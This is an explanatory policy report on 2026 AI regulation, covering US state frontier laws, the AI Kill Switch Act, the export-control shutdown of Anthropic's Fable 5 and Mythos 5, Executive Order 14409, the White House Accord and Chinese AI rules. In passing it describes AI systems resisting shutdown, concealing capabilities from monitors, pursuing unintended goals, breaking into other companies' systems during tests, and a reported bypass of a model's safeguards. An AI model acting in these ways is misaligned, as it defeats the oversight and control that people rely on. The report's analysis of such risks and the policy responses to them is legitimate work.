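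The main addition in Illinois is an annual independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the duty to have a framework begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The Daily Herald reports that legislators delayed the date from 2027 and clarified what an audit should include after hearing from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others.

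The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the law's framework requirements. This should catch a company that promises tests and doesn't run them. It is less useful against a company that promises too little, because the auditor does not judge whether the model is safe.

California enacted two laws on outside checks on AI in September 2026. AB 1405 began as a bill to enrol AI auditors with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a proposal for a voluntary scheme in which private organisations would certify that AI models met safety standards.

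Together, these states have set what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers offer the same models across the country. OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". It had opposed SB 1047, so it may support this approach partly because the later laws require much less.

### Whether a state can forbid a release

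None of the three frontier laws lets a state forbid a release because a model is too capable. A developer in California could find that its model gives expert help with biological weapons, publish a summary of that finding and release the model the same day. The developer would break the law only if it lied about the risk or violated its own framework. New York and Illinois copied this approach, and the audit in the Illinois law does not let the state approve or refuse a model.

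SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have come closer to banning models for being too capable, because they would have made it illegal to release a sufficiently dangerous model. But both also considered the developer's safeguards, so they would still have allowed the release of a very capable model that was well protected. The three enacted laws are still capability rules by the counterfactual test, because the developer of a perfectly accurate and fair model would have the same duties, and models below the compute threshold are exempt. But these laws mostly require reporting, and they make a safeguard binding if the company has promised it.

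During 2026, only California's law had its main duties in force, so California's attorney general was the only one in the three states who could have sued to enforce them. The public may not hear about many incidents, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

SB 1047's shutdown duty has since reappeared in Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

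These companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop a model from producing answers and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident", which means that one of the following has happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
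- the system has done something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- the system has concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system has pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

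In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack and two Anthropic models. They said the models' hacking skills were so advanced that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. The bill fits neither example well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Advanced hacking skill is not a covered incident under the bill, so the department could not shut a model down for that alone. In October Lieu told an audience that people must be able to turn a system off if it has "capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The bill would require companies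 to be able to do that, but the government could order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred.

OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the attack can't have prompted the bill, because the sponsors' draft is dated July 13, about a week earlier. This weakens the concern, described in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He doubts the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and worries that companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. A company's switch also wouldn't stop copies of a model outside its control, such as those made from published weights. Still, it could stop the model in the most likely place, on the company's own servers,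 and no federal law requires companies to have such a switch.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, newly elected to a House Democratic leadership post, wanted a vote before the session ended on January 3, 2027. Brett Guthrie, a senior Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

President Trump's December 2025 order could not repeal any state law, but the White House had more success opposing a bill that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the Senate did not pass it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was also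 a Republican.

In Congress, a draft called the Great American AI Act would have frozen state AI rules for three years. On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced. As introduced, it would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

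Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which made a federal ban on stricter state laws less likely. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, so an audit requirement like the one in Illinois could survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Illinois has already prepared for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state can designate federal requirements at least as strict as its own, and a developer that meets those would not have to comply twice.

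## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government restricted a model that was already on the market, which none of the state laws allows. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

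### From Mythos Preview to the shutdown

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Only selected organisations could use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws before attackers did. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity (InfoQ, 2026).

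The company itself chose to withhold Mythos Preview. But White House officials had been considering reviews of new models since at least the spring, and an early draft of an executive order would have made those reviews mandatory. President Trump put off a signing planned for May 21 because he did not want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which made the reviews voluntary.

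On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against hacking and against sensitive questions about biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

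The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release but did not persuade it. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline.

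### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Much of the order is about defending computer systems. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can share newly found software flaws and coordinate the repairs. The part that concerns new models is section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which works as follows:

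1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
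5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to release a model to banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have access to it from August 2 under the order. In the earlier draft, the period was 90 days.

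The trigger is a benchmark result rather than training compute, and it depends only on capability. A model that made fewer mistakes would probably score higher and so be more likely to qualify. Biometric Update notes that the order creates no new protections for consumers or against discrimination, whereas Biden's order had a section on each.

Outsiders cannot know what a classified test measures. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that developers without security clearances may not learn where the threshold is, and that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise based on older export controls. Officials published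 the speed at which a computer needed a licence but kept their assessment methods secret, and they could likewise publish a list of capabilities that trigger a review. This seems workable, although the list would have to be fairly general to avoid telling attackers what to look for.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

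Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The requirement did not contradict the order's literal text, because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The department relied on export law. Still, a company that read the order on June 2 would have had little reason to expect the requirement.

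### How a rule about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Export Administration Regulations allow the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a particular company, in private, that it needs a licence for something that had not needed one before. The bureau doesn't have to propose a rule or wait for public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been nearly this broad.

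Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreign national anywhere. The restriction on foreigners inside the country depends on the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to a visiting French engineer, the law treats the design as exported to France. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

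Anthropic would therefore have had to know the nationality of everyone who used Fable 5. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also used the model indirectly, through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for internal tools that sent requests to the model automatically. An American retailer's sales software might have sent the model a question from an employee in Mexico without Anthropic or the retailer noticing.

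The letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could have kept some researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* correctly stresses that the government did not order a general shutdown, but officials may well have wanted one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. It also cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's own security systems were stronger. That statement makes sense only if Americans were to lose access too.

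### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any such use. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better because it isn't limited to particular countries, but the department still had to show that using a model is a kind of export.

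Suppose a teacher in Toronto asks Fable 5 to plan a lesson. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, and she receives a page of text. Under the government's apparent theory, Anthropic has exported the model to Canada, even though she never sees its weights or source code.

Harvard Law Review doubts this. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in a 2016 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which also suggests that existing law doesn't reach this far. Rozenshtein takes the bill as evidence that the House thought new legislation necessary.

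The government could reply that a company can copy a model by training its own model on the first one's answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek use it. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the converted version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote. The possibility of copying a model from its answers therefore seems a weak basis for calling every answer a release.

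Rozenshtein describes a narrower, more plausible theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, some of which are cyberattack tools. If a model gave a foreign user working instructions for such a tool, that answer might be an export, although the teacher's lesson plan would not be. To justify a ban on all foreign use under this theory, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. However, the letter named the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

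A control on the model's weights would have been the easiest to defend, because the weights are the technology. But like the AI Diffusion rule, it would have let the public keep using the model over the internet, and it would mainly have affected foreign employees with access to the weights.

EFF, which challenged controls on encryption software in the 1990s on free-speech grounds, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns, particularly if officials impose them without clear standards. Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter on June 23. It argued that using a model over the internet is not a release, and that the model and its answers may count as informational materials, which another trade law protects. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which made an early ruling on these questions less likely.

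### What was new about the order

Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Rozenshtein similarly says the government had never before enforced export controls on the use of an AI model. The earlier cases are consistent with both claims. The United States had controlled exports of some expert systems by 2001 and of certain image-analysis software from 2020, but neither was a frontier model. The AI Diffusion rule covered the weights of the most powerful models, but officials never enforced it.

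A columnist in The Free Press, who sits on an advisory board at Anthropic, wrote that the government had "finally declared an AI model too dangerous for unrestricted use". That fairly describes the order's effect, but the letter contained no such finding and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no specific details of the security concern. Older controls had also already restricted AI for its capability in some sense.

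### Why the government acted

The letter gave no reasons, so the three main explanations for it are based on what officials said and did.

The official explanation is fear of what the model could do in a cyberattack. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past the safeguards, giving users "operability of a cyber weapon". On his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. The order also covered Mythos 5, which fits this explanation. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so the reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards made little difference to it, and officials seem to have been worried about the underlying model's abilities. Or they may have listed both versions to be safe.

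Anthropic disputes how serious the report was. It first said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was testing its own product, but others can check the tests, and the administration has not published its own evidence.

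Both sides could be largely right, since the report may have revealed nothing dangerous and officials may still have feared that somebody would soon find a better method. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also accepts that no developer can make perfect safeguards, and expects that people will eventually find methods that defeat them across a wide range of tasks. Albergotti concludes that if Mythos is very dangerous, Fable 5 potentially is too.

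The disagreement is therefore about how much risk to accept from safeguards known to be imperfect. Anthropic argues that if a narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. The company relies on several layers of protection, including monitoring that should catch attackers who get past the first layer. An official could answer that the standard should be stricter for Fable 5 than for weaker models, because a failure would expose more capability. That position is reasonable, but it requires a way to measure how serious a weakness is, and neither the government nor the industry had one in June.

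A second explanation is that the government wanted to keep the technology from rivals. Its use of export law suggests this, as does Lutnick's June 26 letter, which refers to "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled item ends up with the wrong people. But the controls treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese military laboratory, and officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from Americans as well. Officials also let Fable 5 return worldwide once Anthropic had improved its safeguards against misuse, though those safeguards would not have stopped a foreign company from training its own model on Fable 5's ordinary answers. The government probably used export law just because it was the quickest tool it had.

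The third explanation is that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would have kept defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and a court temporarily blocked the sanctions, which EFF estimates would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. EFF thinks those sanctions were clearly a punishment and suspects the export controls may have been another. After the letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day showed why the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar cyber capabilities.

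There is evidence on the other side too. The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that would gain nothing from hurting it. InfoQ quotes Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that "Fable goes back into general release", and Fable did return to general release within three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but only after it had turned down a request. Hegseth's remark shows that he was pleased with the decision, but not why the Commerce Department made it.

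The government seems to have acted because it feared the model's cyber capability. Its quarrel with Anthropic may explain why officials resorted to compulsion so quickly and took so long to give reasons. It is hard to be confident about either explanation without the government's internal records.

Under any of these explanations, the order was not a response to bias or error. A version of Fable 5 that never gave a wrong answer would have needed the same licence.

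### How Anthropic got its models back

The government relaxed the controls in two stages. Lutnick's June 26 letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". So for four days, the only version available was Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than the safeguards.

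Meanwhile, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also wrongly blocks harmless requests more often, including some routine programming work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is less clear why the government needed to remove the model while Anthropic improved them.

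Anthropic also promised the government several things:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious misuse or ways round the safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help with a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The first criterion is how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what publicly available tools allow. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass in the report behind the June order would score low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same. The scale might have prevented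 the shutdown, but only if officials had agreed to use it and trusted the company's scores.

The shutdown hurt defenders. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts and executives argued that the controls kept them from using the best models to fix software flaws before attackers found them. Axios says allies abroad also lost part of their cyber capability during the weeks of the shutdown. The government, however, gained a better-protected model and more cooperation from a company that had been resisting it.

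### The charge of de facto licensing

For foreign users, the June 12 letter was a licence requirement in the strict legal sense. Critics argue more broadly that the government now decides when any American company may release a frontier model, whatever the executive order states. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, both make this argument.

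Their best evidence is GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company complained that such reviews were not sustainable. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the government's approach as pressure. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

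No law made OpenAI wait for approval, and it would have faced no specified penalty for refusing, but it had just seen what happened to a company that refused. If a developer waits because officials can plausibly force it to, the review works much like a licence. This review also lacked things that make a licence tolerable, such as published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

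This matters partly because discretion is easy to abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in Tom's Hardware that the government could use a role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence of such abuse, but secret rules would make it difficult to detect.

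Executive Order 14409 could not have created an open licensing system by itself. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one. The government used export law as a substitute in June, but that law gives it no clear power over what American companies offer to Americans.

Few critics of the order object to the government having the power to block a model. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism. Transformer says licensing may be necessary but calls the order "the worst version" of it. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. EFF is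 more sceptical and accepts only that the risks may ultimately justify limited rules. Most of the critics want Congress to set the standards.

### A secret framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed it with several large technology companies in Washington the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. It was unclear whether any allied government could count as a trusted partner.

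The companies that know the rules are therefore mostly large. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the text. A small developer with a model unusually good at hacking might not know that officials would expect to see it first. Officials could reasonably keep the test questions secret, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and could not establish which models it covered.

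### The White House Accord

By then the administration had added a public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

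Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
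3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord again addresses dangerous capability and loss of control, and its clause on hacking followed that summer's accidents, in which models under test broke into other companies' systems. However, it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The accord also gives the government no role in approving a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, which had involved officials before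 a release. The accord left in place both the June order and the power that the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic.

On December 3 officials met the companies to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
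| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. They will write the minimum standards themselves and will face no legal penalty for missing either date.

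## China's rules on content and on exporting AI

China has openly reviewed chatbots before their public launch since 2023, while critics complained in 2026 that the US government had started licensing AI models without admitting it. Chinese officials mainly check what a chatbot says, and their motive is neither fear of capability nor concern about bias. A chatbot that makes no mistakes, treats everyone fairly and could never help anyone build a weapon can still break Chinese rules if it makes true statements about a forbidden subject.

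### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. The rules cover software that selects, ranks or generates what people see online, and software that assigns work to drivers and couriers.

The heavier duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". A 2018 regulation had already applied this phrase to forums, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and any other service that lets the public express views or could move them to act together. Because the test does not measure technical capability, a crude message board can meet it while an advanced program for scheduling factory machines does not.

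Within ten working days of starting the service, a company that meets the test must file details of its algorithm, including its type and the company's own assessment of it. The company must also carry out a security assessment. All providers must promote "mainstream values" and may not use algorithms to manipulate lists of trending topics.

Other clauses protect users and workers. People can turn off personalised recommendations, and delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay and rest. A company can't use a customer's habits to charge them an unreasonably different price. The pricing clause deals with unfair treatment, but it protects individual shoppers rather than groups such as women or ethnic minorities.

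### What a chatbot may say

The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A company could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it only for its own research without having to file anything under these measures.

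AI services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or divide the country. The same article contains a bias rule, which requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and other characteristics. It also requires effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. An April 2023 draft would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee.

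A 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values
- nine kinds of discriminatory content
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable content, for services such as medical advice

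The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A company might try to pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics or history. The document therefore requires a separate set of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of them.

Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, officials test the model themselves and companies wait for approval before they launch, so the process works like licensing. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. A company that fails can train its model to answer differently without making it less capable.

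China's content duties fail the counterfactual test both for capability rules and for rules on bias and error. A perfectly accurate model could still violate them, because an accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would be unlawful. The duties also do not become stricter for more capable models or exempt weak ones. Officials may worry more about persuasive models, but persuasiveness does not determine whether the duties apply.

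### Human-like companions

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration's draft, published in December 2025, addressed harm from products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with their users, such as a virtual girlfriend.

The main fear was that these products would make users dependent or manipulate their emotions. The draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. It would also have barred them from designing products with the goal of replacing users' social lives or creating addiction.

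A companion can do this harm without making errors, and a more convincing one may do more of it. In that respect the draft resembled a capability rule. But reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users could also trigger its security assessment, so a simple but popular companion would have faced more scrutiny than a sophisticated one with few users.

### A safety framework without legal force

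The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024, is China's clearest official discussion of dangerous capability. It warns that AI could help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also raises the possibility that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The same document covers bias and unreliable answers.

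The September 2025 revision gives loss of control more prominence and makes preventing it one of the framework's principles. It warns that criminals can misuse models whose weights are public, and recommends that people be able to step in and stop a system in an emergency. It also proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how widely people use it and how intelligent it is, whereas the content rules do not take intelligence into account.

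Like the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons, the framework has no legal force. It could still influence the standards officials use to review models, but the tests show little sign of this so far. The 2024 technical document directs companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but its list of 31 risks does not include having those abilities. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but does not limit models' capabilities.

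### The export catalogue and the sale of TikTok

China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies is binding. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), it contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies whose export the government restricts. The official grounds include national security, the public interest and public morality, which are too broad to explain why any particular technology is listed.

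In August 2020 the government added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to the restricted part, along with several speech technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that this came after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, now needed a licence to sell the algorithm that chooses each user's videos. Beijing could therefore block any sale that included the algorithm, the most valuable part of the app.

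When a forced sale of TikTok came up again in March 2023, China's Commerce Ministry said it would involve exporting technology and would need approval. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's US business to a joint venture controlled by other investors but kept a stake of just under 20%. It licensed the algorithm to the venture, which was to retrain it on American users' data. American politics also shaped this deal, but a licence suited the Chinese government better than a sale.

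Fear of capability does not explain the 2020 entry well. Like the old US entry on neural computers, it covers a type of technology and sets no minimum level of performance. ByteDance could also keep using the algorithm on hundreds of millions of people in China. The timing suggests officials wanted to keep a valuable technology in Chinese hands and gain some leverage over the sale.

### The reports of July 2026

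On July 8, 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on overseas access to China's best AI models and had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The Straits Times published the article as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* attributes the account to three people familiar with the discussions, which had gone on for about a month.

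The possible limits covered closed models and models with published weights, including models not yet released. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that Reuters' sources did not know whether or when the government would adopt the limits. Officials also feared that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws and attack Chinese interests. This fear concerns the capability of an American model, and restricting exports of Chinese models would not make Mythos less dangerous.

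Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that China might add the limits to the next revision of its export catalogue. Its sources said the consultations were about how to stop Western companies from acquiring China's advanced technologies and leading start-ups. According to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministry did not immediately comment.

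The Financial Times was right about the catalogue. On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. In a statement reprinted by the news site ITHome (2026), the Commerce Ministry confirmed that it had consulted major companies beforehand, though it did not name them. The draft was milder than the July reports had suggested:

| Subject | Possible limit reported in July | Draft of October 16 |
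|---|---|---|
| Foreigners using a model online | Restricted access to top models | No control |
| Published weights | Restrictions on downloads by foreign users | Automatic licence to publish, and no control afterwards |
| Chips of Chinese design | A ban on production by foreign chipmakers | Licence to export the design technology, automatic for production abroad |

### Which AI technologies the draft covers

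The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). A separate entry covers the core technology of large models, such as their weights and source code. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a licence would be necessary if a model met any one of three conditions:

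1. The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

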